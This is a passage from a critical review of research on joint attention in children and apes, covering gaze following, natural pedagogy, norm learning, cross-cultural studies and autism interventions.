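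Children encouraged the adult about equally often whether or not they needed her, in 34 per cent of interruptions when they did and 31 per cent when they didn't. This suggests that they didn't treat her only as a tool, since they would then have encouraged her mainly when they needed her. Her reason for stopping made more difference. They encouraged her in 39 per cent of interruptions when she was unable to go on and 26 per cent when she was unwilling. Toddlers were evidently responding to what she wanted to do, as well as to the fact that she had stopped.

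This makes the tool explanation much less likely, but a toddler who hands a dropped train back to someone who has just said "whoops" may only be helping her, which doesn't require a joint goal. To test this, the adult could drop something unrelated to the game. If children returned it just as quickly, helpfulness would be enough to explain the result. The experiment also doesn't test joint attention directly, since the adult didn't vary whether she and the child were attending to the game together.

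Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera say that much of the evidence for their account of human cooperation comes from comparing apes and children. By the age of three, children who get their own reward first will keep working until their partner is rewarded too, while chimpanzees in a similar situation did not. But the contrast is less sharp than the 2006 experiment made it look. The 2012 paper itself cites studies in which some apes tried to get a partner to resume an activity. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review critical of the theory, objects that the theory's supporters dismiss the calls chimpanzees make during group hunts as mere excitement. *Revisiting the human 'interaction engine'*, an overview of research on social coordination, describes work by Federico Rossano and colleagues in which both preschool children and apes communicated when entering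 and leaving a joint activity. The children differed from the apes in how quickly they moved between activities and how many partners they had.

Evidence on whether chimpanzees use such signals to solve a coordination problem is still scarce, according to Voinov, Call and colleagues (2020) in *Chimpanzee Coordination and Potential Communication in a Two-touchscreen Turn-taking Game*.

### Closeness after watching together

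None of the stag hunt experiments separated friendliness from joint attention by having the partner give the other children an equally warm look at some other moment. Wolf and Tomasello's video experiment with children and apes comes close to separating the two.

In *Human children, but not great apes, become socially closer* (Wolf and Tomasello, 2020), 64 children aged between two and a half and three sat behind a stranger, who watched a one-minute film of animals. She turned and made eye contact with each child once, with half of them as the film began and with the rest only afterwards, when they came back into the room. She then held out a toy, and the researchers timed how long the child took to come and touch it. Children took 17 seconds on average after the early look and 33 seconds after the late one, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 30 seconds.

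The timing of the friendly look thus mattered, and a look was not enough by itself. If anything, the late look should have worked better, because it was fresher in the child's mind. But children who got it had first spent a minute behind a stranger who seemed not to know they were there, so they may have been slower to approach because they felt ignored, rather than because they had not shared the film. A look just before the film started would help to decide between these explanations, since the adult would have acknowledged the child without sharing the film.

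The 19 apes in the same study approached no faster after the early look. But *Visually attending to a video together facilitates great ape social closeness* (Wolf and Tomasello, 2019) found that chimpanzees and bonobos were quicker to approach a human who had watched a video with them than one who had sat in the same place reading a book. *Watching a video together creates social closeness between children and adults* (Wolf and Tomasello, 2020) found the same difference in children aged two and a half. Parallel attention thus seems to create some closeness in both apes and children, and the early look adds to it only in children.

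The effect may depend on being in the same room. Wolf and Dotson (2025), in *Online experience sharing without explicit social interaction does not foster social bonding*, tested 144 American adults in video calls of two or four people. Some were told that everyone was watching the same video on a shared screen. Others watched it while their partners, who were actually recordings, looked at their phones. Afterwards, participants in both conditions reported practically the same closeness to their partners.

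This result is surprising if mutual awareness is what matters, since the first group had been told they were watching together. Wolf and Dotson suggest that people need cues that video calls remove, such as eye contact and seeing what the other person is looking at. But the study also differed from the earlier ones by testing adults and asking how close they felt instead of timing how fast they approached, so the screen may not be the only reason. Still, the result suggests that telling people they are watching together can't always replace a glance between them, which matters for anyone who hopes to build joint attention into a program that people meet only on a screen.

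### Years of practice before the test

In the experiments that varied a look, children were randomly assigned to receive it or not, so the look very probably caused the difference in what they did over the next minute or so. Tomasello is an author on all of these experiments with children, so tests by other groups would make the findings more secure. Even if replicated, the findings would only cover how a cue affects children who already know how to use it.

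By age four, a child has spent about three years sharing attention with other people. If she goes for the better prize in a stag hunt after an adult makes eye contact with her, those years may have taught her to form a "we" with a partner, as Tomasello's theory holds. Or she may have learned that adults who look at her that way usually help, as a learning account would hold. Or her ability to cooperate may have developed for other reasons, and eye contact later became a useful signal for it. All three explanations predict the same result. To test whether joint attention builds the ability to cooperate, researchers would have to change how much joint attention young children get and later observe how they treat their partners.

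## Experiments on how children learn from teaching and take up norms

A child may take eye contact from an adult before a stag hunt as a sign that the adult will cooperate, and eye contact before a demonstration as a sign that there is something to learn. The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely built on the idea that eye contact can signal teaching in their theory of natural pedagogy, which holds that babies are born ready to be taught. If they are right, the signals that usually start joint attention also help children pick up skills and customs from adults.

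### Natural pedagogy

Suppose a girl sees her father twist the lid off a jar to get some jam. She learns that this jar is now open. If he first says her name and looks at her, she may conclude that he is showing her how jars open, which she can apply to jars she has never seen. According to the theory of natural pedagogy, she draws this broader conclusion because these ostensive cues lead her to expect knowledge that is meant for her and holds generally.

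*Meaning as mentalization* lists three such cues that babies may recognise from four or five months: eye contact, the high, sing-song speech that adults use with babies, and responses that take turns with the baby's own actions. In *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy*, Csibra proposes that babies can tell that someone means to communicate with them before they know what the message is. They could do this by reacting to the cues almost as they would to a code, without having to work out what the adult is thinking.

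The theory predicts that babies follow an adult's gaze and copy an adult's actions mainly after an ostensive cue. It also includes the claim that babies inherit these tendencies, which evolved because they made babies better pupils. The prediction about behaviour could be correct even if babies learn the tendencies rather than inherit them.

### Following a gaze after eye contact

The best-known evidence comes from *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals* (Senju and Csibra, 2008), in which 40 six-month-olds, in four groups of ten, watched videos of a woman. She sat looking down at a table with a toy on either side of her, then turned to look at one of them. For one group, she looked up into the camera and raised her eyebrows before turning. For another, she kept looking down while a moving cartoon covered her head for the same two seconds.

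An eye tracker recorded which toy each baby looked at first after the woman began to turn. Over six videos, the baby's score was

(c − i) / (c + i)

where c is the number of first looks at the woman's toy and i the number at the other one. A baby who looks at her toy four times out of six scores 0.33, and babies who choose at random score 0 on average.

The babies who got eye contact scored well above 0, while those who saw the cartoon did not. Both groups had looked at the woman's head for about a second and a half beforehand, so the cartoon had held the babies' attention as well as eye contact had. The other two groups saw the cartoon and heard a voice say "Hello". The group that heard the tone people use with babies followed the woman's gaze, but the group that heard a flat, adult tone did not.

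The woman was on video and couldn't see the babies, so there was no joint attention in the strict sense. Senju and Csibra varied whether she seemed to be addressing them. Their groups were very small, and they left out another 21 babies, mostly for inattention. Other researchers have since found the same pattern in five- to seven-month-old babies in Vanuatu, according to *Learning Process of Gaze Following*, so it doesn't seem to depend on Western parenting.

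A much larger study shows that the gaze following itself is reliable. In *The development of gaze following in monolingual and bilingual infants*, Byers-Heinlein, Tsui and colleagues (2020) showed the original eye-contact videos to 322 infants in 11 laboratories in eight countries. They tested whether babies who hear two languages follow gaze better than babies who hear one, and found no reliable difference. Among six- to nine-month-olds who heard one language, the average score was 0.79 standard deviations above chance, with a plausible range from 0.28 to 1.29. The same measure is 1.30 for Senju and Csibra's ten babies, so the small study probably overestimated the effect. The larger study had no group without eye contact, so it can't show whether babies need eye contact to follow gaze.

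Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, tested whether any striking movement works as well as a cue addressed to the baby. They showed 22 six-month-olds similar videos, in which the woman did one of five things before turning to a toy: she looked at the baby, shivered while looking down, nodded, nodded while looking at the baby, or did nothing. Shivering is hard to miss but isn't addressed to anyone. The babies followed her gaze after eye contact and after shivering, but not when she had done nothing. The researchers concluded that a central claim of natural pedagogy is false.

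Senju, Csibra and others replied in a commentary, reprinted as *For the record* by Csibra, Hernik and colleagues. They pointed out that the study used one-tailed tests and a formula that more than doubled the effect sizes. With ordinary two-tailed tests, gaze following was statistically significant only after eye contact. Each baby also saw every version, so a cue in one video could have affected how the baby watched the next. When the woman did nothing before turning her head, babies looked at her face for about a quarter of a second less than in the other versions, so they may have missed the turn.

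The statistical objections are correct, but they are not enough to defend the theory. With the right formula, the effect is 0.46 for eye contact and 0.44 for shivering. One is just inside the usual limit for significance and the other just outside, which is no reason to think that babies treated them differently. The point about looking at the face also fits the rival explanation, that cues work by getting babies to watch. Researchers later ran a similar comparison with 94 six-month-olds, each of whom saw only one version. The babies again followed gaze both with and without signs that the woman meant to communicate.

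Heyes (2016), in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, found another problem with Senju and Csibra's first comparison. The woman's head turned from the baby to the toy in the eye-contact condition but started bowed in the cartoon condition, and babies may have found that second movement harder to track. They may also have had trouble shifting their attention from the cartoon. Neither point explains the effect of the voice, because both groups who heard "Hello" saw the same pictures. But a high, lively voice might simply make babies more alert.

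*Physiological arousal explains infant gaze following in various social contexts* describes a design that avoids the problem with the head movement. In every version, the woman raises her head with her eyes shut. She then opens them, shivers or does nothing. The study links gaze following to how aroused the babies are. If that is right, eye contact increases gaze following because it excites babies, and other exciting things should increase it too.

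Six-month-olds can very likely follow a gaze without being addressed, though eye contact and a friendly voice help. It remains unclear whether babies take these cues as communication. *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a systematic review, found only a few experiments that compared them with equally striking signals not addressed to anyone, and the results were inconsistent.

### Looking in the wrong place

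Natural pedagogy makes a more surprising prediction about a search error in infants that Piaget made famous. An adult hides a toy several times under one of two covers, A, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides it under the other cover, B, in full view of the baby, but babies of about ten months often still search under A.

Topál and colleagues (2008), in *Infants' perseverative search errors are induced by pragmatic misinterpretation*, suggested that the adult accidentally causes this mistake. In the usual procedure, she looks at the baby and talks to him as she hides the toy. If he takes this as a lesson, he may learn that toys like this belong under A, when she only meant to show where the toy was at that moment. When the experimenter hid the toy without these signals, the error rate at ten months dropped from 81 to 41 per cent. This is a large drop, but the remaining errors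 mean that something else must also contribute.

In *Comment on "Infants' Perseverative Search Errors"*, Spencer, Dineva and Smith (2009) proposed a simpler explanation. A baby who is busy looking at a friendly face may form a memory of the toy's new location, B, that is too weak to override the habit of reaching to A. Their computer simulation reproduced the babies' behaviour this way, without assuming that babies expect to be taught. The two explanations make different predictions about a distraction that isn't communicative, such as a light flashing beside the adult's head. It should cause just as many errors if the problem is weak memory, but fewer if the errors depend on the baby feeling addressed.

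Dogs make the same mistake. Topál, Gergely and colleagues (2009), in *Differential sensitivity to human communication in dogs, wolves and human infants*, found that dogs searched in the wrong place in 75 per cent of trials when the person hiding the object communicated with them, 39 per cent when the person didn't communicate, and 17 per cent when no person seemed to be involved. They think the signals work differently in the two species, and that a dog may take them as an order while a baby takes them as information. But if a dog can make the error without expecting to be taught general knowledge, a higher error rate after eye contact doesn't prove that a baby expects it.

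### Copying what an adult does

In a 2002 experiment by Gergely and colleagues, 14-month-olds watched a woman turn on a light by touching a box with her forehead. They copied the forehead touch more often when her hands had been free than when a blanket had covered them. One interpretation is that babies assume someone with free hands must have a reason for using her head. Király and colleagues later found the same difference only when the woman had made eye contact with the baby and called the baby by name.

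Heyes questions both results. The babies who got no eye contact also sat on the floor two metres away and then moved to the table for their own turn. They probably saw less, and babies tend to copy less when they have to move between watching and acting. The blanket result may have come from distraction, because when Beisert and colleagues let babies get used to a woman wrapped in a blanket, the babies copied her head touch just as often as when her hands were free.

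Ostensive cues seem to increase copying. *The development of social learning* cites experiments in which children of 15 to 18 months were more likely to copy an adult who addressed them than one who addressed nobody. It suggests the cues may also help children divide a stream of movement into steps. Results for other kinds of learning are mixed. A study of nine-month-olds listed in *Revisiting the Object‐Processing Paradigm in the Study of Gaze Cues* used eye contact, the baby's name and a lively voice to introduce a toy. Afterwards, these babies preferred a new toy about as much as babies who had received none of the cues, which suggests both groups had learned the first toy's appearance equally well.

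A better test would compare speech that addresses the baby with speech that doesn't. *Ostensive signals support learning from novel attention cues during infancy* describes such a test, in which a flashing square showed babies where an object was about to appear. Before the square flashed, the babies saw a smiling face talking to them, two puppets talking to each other, or nothing. In the study, the face helped them learn from the square, a cue they had no earlier reason to trust. The puppets make this result more convincing because they were also social and made sounds, although a face looking straight at a baby may still be more exciting than two puppets talking to each other.

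Heyes mainly disagrees with Csibra and Gergely about where babies' responses come from. Chicks and rats also respond to sounds or hands that react to what they do, and dogs and horses respond to high-pitched calls like those people use with babies. A liking for these cues is therefore unlikely to have evolved to help human babies learn from teachers. A more plausible function is to help babies bond with their caregivers. Babies could then learn what the cues are good for through the kind of reward learning that Chris Moore and Valerie Corkum proposed for gaze following. Heyes calls this cultural pedagogy, because on this account children learn from adults how to be taught.

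The evidence fits Heyes's account better, though it doesn't rule out some inherited readiness. This is encouraging for engineers, because a learning agent that starts without any special sensitivity to teachers might acquire it from experience.

### What a teacher leaves out

A child who trusts a teacher can learn from what the teacher doesn't show. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, work out how far a sensible pupil should go, using Bayes' rule:

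P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis about a toy, d is the demonstration, and P(h) is how likely h seemed before the demonstration. P(d | h) is the probability of d if h is true, which depends on why the adult gave the demonstration. Bonawitz and colleagues assume that a teacher picks the demonstration that will make the pupil most confident of the truth. A teacher who knows all of a toy's functions should therefore demonstrate them all.

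Suppose a child thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a squeaking toy also lights up. If it does, a helpful teacher would show the light with probability 0.9 and only the squeak with probability 0.1. If it doesn't, she would show only the squeak. After seeing only the squeak, the child should lower the probability of a light to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 0.09. If someone makes the toy squeak by accident, the probability should stay at 0.5, because the accident is equally likely whether or not the toy has a light. The probability should also stay at or near 0.5 if the teacher has to leave before she finishes.

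Bonawitz and colleagues tested this with 85 children aged four to six in a science museum. The toy was a set of coloured pipes that squeaked when someone pulled one tube. It also had a hidden light, a pad that played notes and a mirror inside a tube. In the teaching condition, the experimenter said she would show how her toy worked and made it squeak twice. In the interrupted condition, she did the same, then said she had to go and write something down. In the accidental condition, she seemed to discover the squeak by chance, and in the last condition, she only showed the child the toy. She then invited all the children to figure out how it worked.

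| | Taught | Interrupted | Accidental | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent playing | 119 s | 180 s | 133 s | 206 s |
| Different actions tried | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Share of playing time spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | – |
| Other functions found, out of three | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

The children who had been taught explored less and found about half a function fewer on average, even though the experimenter had encouraged them to explore. The difference is small, but it came from a single friendly demonstration that lasted a few seconds.

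The interrupted condition is the most useful one for understanding joint attention. Those children got the same demonstration as the taught children, addressed to them in the same way, but explored more. So shared attention with a teacher didn't narrow their play by itself. They seem to have considered whether she had finished. The significance tests compared the taught children with the other three groups combined, so they don't establish that the taught and interrupted groups differed from each other. The averages for these two groups do differ in the expected direction on every measure.

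In a second experiment, Bonawitz and colleagues found that children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after overhearing an adult teach another adult. This makes sense if children assume that a teacher leaves out what an adult pupil already knows, but shows another child everything that they would need too. It also means that children can learn from teaching that isn't directed at them, so ostensive cues such as eye contact are useful but not necessary evidence that someone is teaching.

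### Protesting at a broken rule

Children learn how a toy works when someone teaches them about it, but when someone teaches them a game, they may also learn how people ought to play. A norm is a rule that people in a group treat as binding and defend when someone breaks it. Children who follow a rule may only want to avoid trouble. *The emergence of human prosociality* argues that children reveal more when they object to someone else breaking a rule, even though the violation does not harm them, because this suggests that they care about the group's way of doing things.

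Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested whether two- and three-year-olds object when someone breaks a rule of a game. An adult taught each child a simple game, and then a puppet asked to join in and made a mistake. In a control condition, the puppet did the same thing in a situation where it wasn't a mistake. Children of both ages protested, criticised or tried to teach the puppet more often when it had broken the rule, so they weren't objecting simply because they disliked the action. The three-year-olds' responses were more explicit.

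Children in such studies may get some practice at noticing mistakes. In *How to Dax?*, they first saw a puppet make obvious errors, such as trying to draw with a broken pencil. This practice is less of a problem for comparisons between conditions when the control group gets it too, but children might protest less outside the laboratory.

Joint attention was present throughout the 2008 experiments, since the adult and the child learned and played the game together, but the researchers didn't vary it. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) varied something close to it, the cues that go with teaching. Three-year-olds saw an adult perform an unfamiliar action with or without these cues. The adult also acted either as if the action was well known or as if she was making it up on the spot. She never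 said that this was the right way to do it.

The children treated the action as a norm when the adult had seemed to recognise what she was doing, whether or not she gave teaching cues. Heyes cites the same experiment as evidence that being addressed doesn't make three-year-olds imitate more. Children of this age can apparently pick up a norm without a teacher if they can see that an adult is doing something in an established way.

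In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) found that three-year-olds inferred a norm from one action by an adult who gave no sign, in words or behaviour, that a norm existed. The children then corrected others who acted differently. Schmidt and colleagues call them "promiscuous normativists" because they so readily infer what everyone should do from what one person does.

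*Rethinking Norm Psychology* objects that children who have seen one person do something once, with nobody approving, have no evidence of a norm. It suggests that they protest because something unexpected has happened and they fear losing the approval or warm feeling they associate with the first action. By the age of two or three, some children have learned that words like "No!" and "must" get other people to change what they are doing, so on this account the protest is more an attempt to change someone's behaviour than a judgement of it.

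The control condition in the 2008 study doesn't rule out surprise as the reason children objected, because a child who has learned a game expects different actions inside and outside it. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* proposes making the right and wrong actions equally familiar before the puppet arrives. If children still objected only to the wrong one, surprise would be a poor explanation. Their wording already counts somewhat against it. *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans* notes that from about three, children often say how "we" do something or how "it is done", which sounds like more than a personal wish. Still, children could have picked up these phrases from adults because the phrases are effective.

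Teaching cues seem to affect how firmly children hold on to a norm. In *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) showed three-year-olds how to use a new object, either teaching the action or just performing it. Several other people then used the object differently, one after another. Children in both groups protested at first, but those who had been taught kept protesting for longer. They may have thought that a lesson carried more authority than the behaviour of several strangers. Or they may just have watched more closely and remembered the action better. The researchers could check this by asking children to show how the adult had used the object.

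This could also be a disadvantage. If several people do something differently from how the child was taught, the teacher may have been wrong, or there may be more than one proper way to do it. A child who keeps correcting them is slower to find this out.

### Norms without a teacher

Children also create their own norms. In *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms*, Göckeritz, Schmidt and Tomasello (2014) gave groups of three five-year-olds a game to play together without telling them the rules. Over repeated sessions, the groups developed their own ways of playing and began to treat them as the way the game should be played. When they explained the game to newcomers, they used more general and impersonal language, as if the rules applied to anyone who wanted to play.

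Nobody told these five-year-olds what was right, so their norms must have come partly from working together. "Cultural Learning Redux" (Tomasello, 2016) treats making rules with others as part of how children learn a culture, alongside imitation and teaching. But the children could see and talk to one another throughout, and the experiment did not vary how much attention they shared. Three children who had each worked out the game alone might have explained it to a newcomer just as firmly. By age five, they had also heard adults lay down many rules, and could have been copying the way adults do it.

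Children don't accept every demonstration. In a study by Pinkham and Jaswal that Heyes describes, 18-month-olds who had already discovered that they could turn on a light by hand preferred their own method and didn't copy an adult who used her forehead, even though she had addressed them and her hands were free.

Older children can resist an adult's example on moral grounds. In *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds*, children watched an adult punish a character in a pretend world of dolls and then took a turn themselves. When the adult had punished a doll that had done nothing antisocial, the four-year-olds usually punished the badly behaved one instead. They were otherwise strongly inclined to imitate, so a lack of interest in the adult doesn't alone explain their choice. Children may find it easier to resist a bad example when the victim is plainly innocent than when the rule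 is arbitrary, as in a made-up game, and they have no other way of knowing what is right.

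## Observational, cross-cultural and training studies of joint attention in children

Suppose a girl often shares attention with her father at age one and has a large vocabulary at two. Joint attention may have helped her learn the words. But her father may also talk to her a lot, which would help with both, or she may just be developing early. Joint attention and vocabulary would be correlated in all three cases, so the correlation alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

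### Following the same children over time

Carpenter, Nagell and Tomasello (1998), in *Social cognition, joint attention, and communicative competence from 9 to 15 months*, visited 24 infants monthly and measured how they shared attention, followed gazes and points, imitated, gestured and began to use language. According to Moll and colleagues, the joint attention skills emerged quickly, correlated with one another and were all in place by 12 months. Tomasello's theory attributes this pattern to a single new ability to think about other people's thoughts. But infants who mature early will develop most skills early, so the skills could correlate without depending on that ability. The visits also started at nine months. Nearly all the infants Salter and Carpenter tested had made a bid for joint attention before that age, so the 1998 study would have missed a slower start.

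Many studies have linked joint attention in infancy to later vocabulary. *Do the Eyes Have It?* describes one in which six-month-olds who followed gaze more later had larger vocabularies, at ages up to two years. In another study, responding to joint attention at 14 months predicted children's speech at 24 months even after the researchers adjusted for general cognitive development, which makes early maturation a less likely explanation.

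A parent's influence is harder to rule out. *Caregivers' contingent comments* (Rollins, 2003) found that caregivers' comments on what a nine-month-old was doing were related to the child's later language, even after controlling for the child's joint attention skill. A parent who comments often probably gives a child both more shared attention and more words.

Tomasello and Farrar (1986), in *Joint attention and early language*, first filmed 24 children with their mothers. Children had larger vocabularies at 21 months if their mothers had tended to talk about things the children were already attending to, and smaller ones if their mothers had tried to redirect their attention. This correlation could arise just because mothers have to work harder to engage children who know few words. So, in an experiment, an adult taught new words to ten 17-month-olds. The children learned a word better when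 they were already attending to the object than when the adult used the word to draw their attention to it. Because the adult controlled when each word was said, the timing very probably caused the difference. But parallel attention would explain the result just as well, since a child may only need to be looking at an object when she hears its name.

Sander, Çetinçelik and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Joint Attention*, examined whether shared awareness adds anything to looking at the same object. They scored the same videos of 39 British mothers and their 12-month-olds in two ways. One measure counted any period of at least half a second when both looked at the same toy. The stricter measure required one partner to direct the other's attention, the other to respond, and the first to acknowledge the response. It also accepted touch, gesture and speech as evidence of attention.

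The two measures often gave different results. Of the 634 times a mother named a toy, 116 fell within joint attention on both measures, 84 only on the looking measure and 186 only on the stricter one. Each measure helped predict the child's spoken vocabulary at 15 months, beyond what the child could already say at 12 months and how often the mother named things. When Sander and colleagues considered both measures together, only the stricter one still helped predict vocabulary.

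This is some of the best evidence that shared awareness matters for learning words, but it is weaker than it looks. The analysis treats each of nearly 400 checklist words as a separate observation, although the data come from only 39 children. When the researchers predicted the vocabularies of children they had left out of the calculation, the stricter measure explained 62 per cent of the variation on average and the looking measure 57 per cent. Episodes also lasted 29 seconds on average by the stricter measure and 3 seconds by the other, so the stricter one may partly reflect how long a child stayed absorbed in a toy. That would fit the sustained attention hypothesis described in *The Role of Attention in Dyadic Social Interaction*, which holds that sharing attention helps infants learn words by keeping them looking at an object for longer. If that is right, a toy that held an infant's attention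 just as long without a partner's involvement should help just as much, provided someone named it.

### Following hands

If infants share attention mainly by following gaze, they should look at their parents' faces often. Yu and Smith (2013), in *Joint Attention without Gaze Following*, tested this with 17 infants aged 11 to 15 months. Each infant sat across a small table from a parent, with three new toys between them, and both wore head-mounted eye trackers. They played for four minutes in all.

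| | Infants | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the toys | 62% | 48% |
| Time spent looking at the partner's face | 12% | 37% |
| Highest rate of looking at the partner's face just before following their lead | 27% | 54% |
| Average time taken to follow the partner's look to a toy | 0.8 s | 1.0 s |

Infant and parent looked at the same toy at the same time for about a third of the session, and infants led almost as often as parents. Infants looked at the parent's face too rarely for gaze following to explain much of this, and seem to have followed hands instead. At least one partner was holding a toy 93 per cent of the time, and when an infant followed a parent's look, the parent was usually more likely than at other times to be holding that toy. People tend to look at what they are handling, so an infant who watches a parent's hands will often look where the parent is looking.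 Hands are also easier to follow than gaze, because a hand touching a toy shows clearly which toy it is. Even two-year-olds can't follow gaze alone when several possible targets are close together.

This is a problem for accounts in which infants must use an adult's eyes to work out what the adult is attending to. It is less of a problem for the broader idea that infants understand other people's intentions, since they may be able to tell what someone wants from a reaching hand. Yu and Smith also measured only whether both partners were looking at the same thing, which is parallel attention by the definition used here. This doesn't establish whether the infants knew, perhaps from the parent's voice, that they were sharing the toy.

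Eye contact had no clear relation to when these episodes began, although in the stag hunt experiments an expressive look made children much more likely to cooperate. The two results are compatible if people use hands to find out what a partner is attending to and eye contact to show that they intend to act together. Gaze can also help people find out what a partner is attending to. *Gaze facilitates responsivity during hand coordinated joint attention* (Caruana, Inkley and colleagues, 2021) found that people in virtual reality responded faster to a partner's pointing when they could also use the partner's gaze. Infants also can't follow hands to something out of reach unless someone points.

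Yu and Smith's result means a robot might not need realistic eyes to show people what it is attending to. People may be able to tell from what it reaches for, as long as its attention and movements are as closely linked as a person's.

Parents may also reward babies for following a point. Leavens, Sansone and colleagues (2014), in *Putting the "Joy" in joint attention*, asked 73 parents to hold their babies on their laps and point at dolls across the room whenever one moved and called out "Hey, baby!". Parents were smiling in 33 per cent of trials when the doll started and 71 per cent when their arm was fully extended. These smiles could be the kind of reward that, according to learning accounts, teaches babies to follow gaze. But the parents pointed every time a doll moved, so they may have been smiling at the doll. The study also didn't test whether the smiles taught the babies anything.

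### Gaze in different societies

Gredebäck, Astor and colleagues (2025), in *Infant Gaze Following Is Stable Across Markedly Different Cultures*, tested 809 nine-month-olds in Uganda, Zimbabwe, Sweden and Bhutan, and found that they followed gaze to a similar degree in all four countries. Bohn, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *A universal of human social cognition*, tested 1,377 older children, mostly aged three to eight, in 17 communities on five continents. On a tablet, each child saw a cartoon person watch a balloon fall behind a hedge. The child then had to touch the place where the hidden balloon had landed, using the direction of the person's eyes.

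Bohn and colleagues looked for larger errors towards the sides of the screen, which children should make if they use the direction of the eyes to locate the balloon. If the eyes are at height h above the ground and look down at an angle θ from the vertical, the balloon is h × tan θ to the side. Suppose h is 10 centimetres and a child misjudges the angle by 3 degrees. She will miss the balloon by about 0.5 centimetres when it is directly below the eyes, but can miss it by 1.1 centimetres when it is at 45 degrees.

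Children made larger errors at the sides than in the middle in all 17 communities. This pattern would also appear if children ignored the eyes and always touched the middle, but a model in which they used the eyes fitted the data far better in every community. Average accuracy differed between communities, though much less than between individual children. It was lowest where the fewest children had access to touchscreens, so it is not a sound basis for ranking communities by how well their children follow gaze.

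The children thus seem to process gaze in the same way everywhere, but this doesn't show that the ability is innate, because children in every society grow up among people who look at things and could learn the same method. It also doesn't show that they understand what the cartoon person knows, since a computer program that estimated the angle of the eyes with some error would produce the same pattern. *Early Social Experience Affects the Development of Eye Gaze Processing* (Senju, Vernetti and colleagues, 2015) followed 14 sighted infants of blind parents, who can't communicate with them by gaze in the usual way, and concluded that experience does affect how gaze processing develops.

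Societies may differ more in how often infants and adults share attention to objects. Leavens and colleagues cite 1.6 per cent of observed intervals for !Kung infants in southern Africa and about 4.5 per cent for a North American sample. But Nilsson Gerholm and colleagues report 17 to 18 per cent of interaction time for 14-month-olds in Mozambique and 26 per cent for eight children in a Nigerian village, some of whom were over two. These studies differ so much in the children's ages and what they counted that the figures are weak evidence of which societies share attention more.

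The usual measures may also favour a Western way of sharing attention. In *Joint Attention in Human and Chimpanzee Infants in Varied Socio‐Ecological Contexts*, Bard, Keller and colleagues (2021) describe the standard picture as an infant who happily looks or gestures to a woman to share interest in an object. In *Great ape infants' face touching and its role in social engagement*, Felicio and Bard (2025) point out that mutual gaze is a common sign of engagement among Western middle-class families, who often interact with babies at a distance. In many rural and small-scale communities, touch is more common. A researcher who counts only looks could miss the attention a mother and baby share while she carries him on her back.

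An interim report on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a project that followed 48 mothers and infants in the UK and 46 in Uganda. At 18 months, the Ugandan infants were more likely to help someone, although the British mothers gave more explicit encouragement. The two groups were equally likely to share. These results are a reason to doubt that children need the Western style to become helpful. The researchers also planned to test the children's cooperation at four to five years, which could show whether early joint attention predicts it in both societies.

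### Chimpanzees in two nurseries

Researchers can't experimentally give human infants less attention, but a primate centre in the United States raised chimpanzees under two care regimes. Bard, Bakeman and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional engagements predict and enhance social cognition in young chimpanzees*, studied 49 infants whose mothers couldn't look after them. Under the standard regime, a caregiver looked after about 13 infants and spent an hour a day with them. Under the other regime, each caregiver had one or two infants, spent five hours with them every weekday and communicated with them in ways natural to chimpanzees.

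Examiners tested the chimpanzee infants monthly from 5 to 12 months on a scale made for human babies, and the researchers compared the results with American norms from around 1960. The joint attention tasks included copying what the examiner did with a toy. Chimpanzees from both nurseries passed more of these tasks than human infants at 5 to 7 months, but the humans were ahead from 10 months. The chimpanzees that received more responsive care did better than the other chimpanzees. They were also more cooperative, meaning they more readily passed toys back and forth with the examiner, and by 12 months they scored slightly higher on cooperativeness than the human infants.

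Chimpanzees that were better at joint attention also tended to be more cooperative, with a correlation of 0.49 at 9 to 12 months. But this link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the nursery, the infant's mood and simpler social and object skills. A common cause could produce a correlation of this size. For example, if a cheerful mood correlated at 0.7 with each of two otherwise unrelated abilities, the abilities would correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In the human norms, joint attention rose steeply over these months while cooperativeness hardly changed, which also suggests that one doesn't simply cause the other.

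This study is the most direct evidence so far against the idea that joint attention underlies cooperation, but the examiner rated both mood and cooperativeness just after the test. An infant who enjoyed passing toys would score high on both, so adjusting for mood may have removed part of what makes an infant cooperative. The study also can't settle how the two species differ, because the human infants lived with their families and the chimpanzees lived in a laboratory.

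Chimpanzees sometimes seem to share attention in the wild. The CORDIS report describes joint attention in non-human primates even under a strict definition, though human mothers and infants engaged in it significantly more when given the same thing to look at. *Early communicative gestures in human and chimpanzee 1-year-olds* found that chimpanzee infants held mutual gaze more often than human infants did. The measurements are uncertain, since *Detecting joint attention events in mother-infant dyads* found that untrained observers couldn't reliably tell which looks were meant to share something.

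### Teaching joint attention to autistic children

Randomised trials can test whether joint attention causes later skills, because they change how much practice some children get. Most of these trials have involved autistic children, who tend to initiate joint attention less often than other children on standard tests. One of the best-known programmes is JASPER (Joint Attention, Symbolic Play, Engagement, and Regulation), developed by the psychologist Connie Kasari and colleagues. An adult joins in the child's play and uses it to help the child practise pointing, showing and sharing.

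A 2025 meta-analysis, *Effectiveness and experiences of early intensive behavioral and naturalistic developmental behavior interventions*, pooled trials of programmes based on applied behaviour analysis, which uses rewards to teach skills. The programmes improved joint attention by 0.27 standard deviations (plausible range 0.04 to 0.49), enough to move an average child ahead of about 61 per cent of the comparison group, but the certainty of this evidence is low. The estimated effect on the severity of autism symptoms was 0.73, but results varied so much between trials that the true average could be anywhere from just below zero to 1.51. The review reports this as no effect, although it would be more accurate to call the effect unknown.

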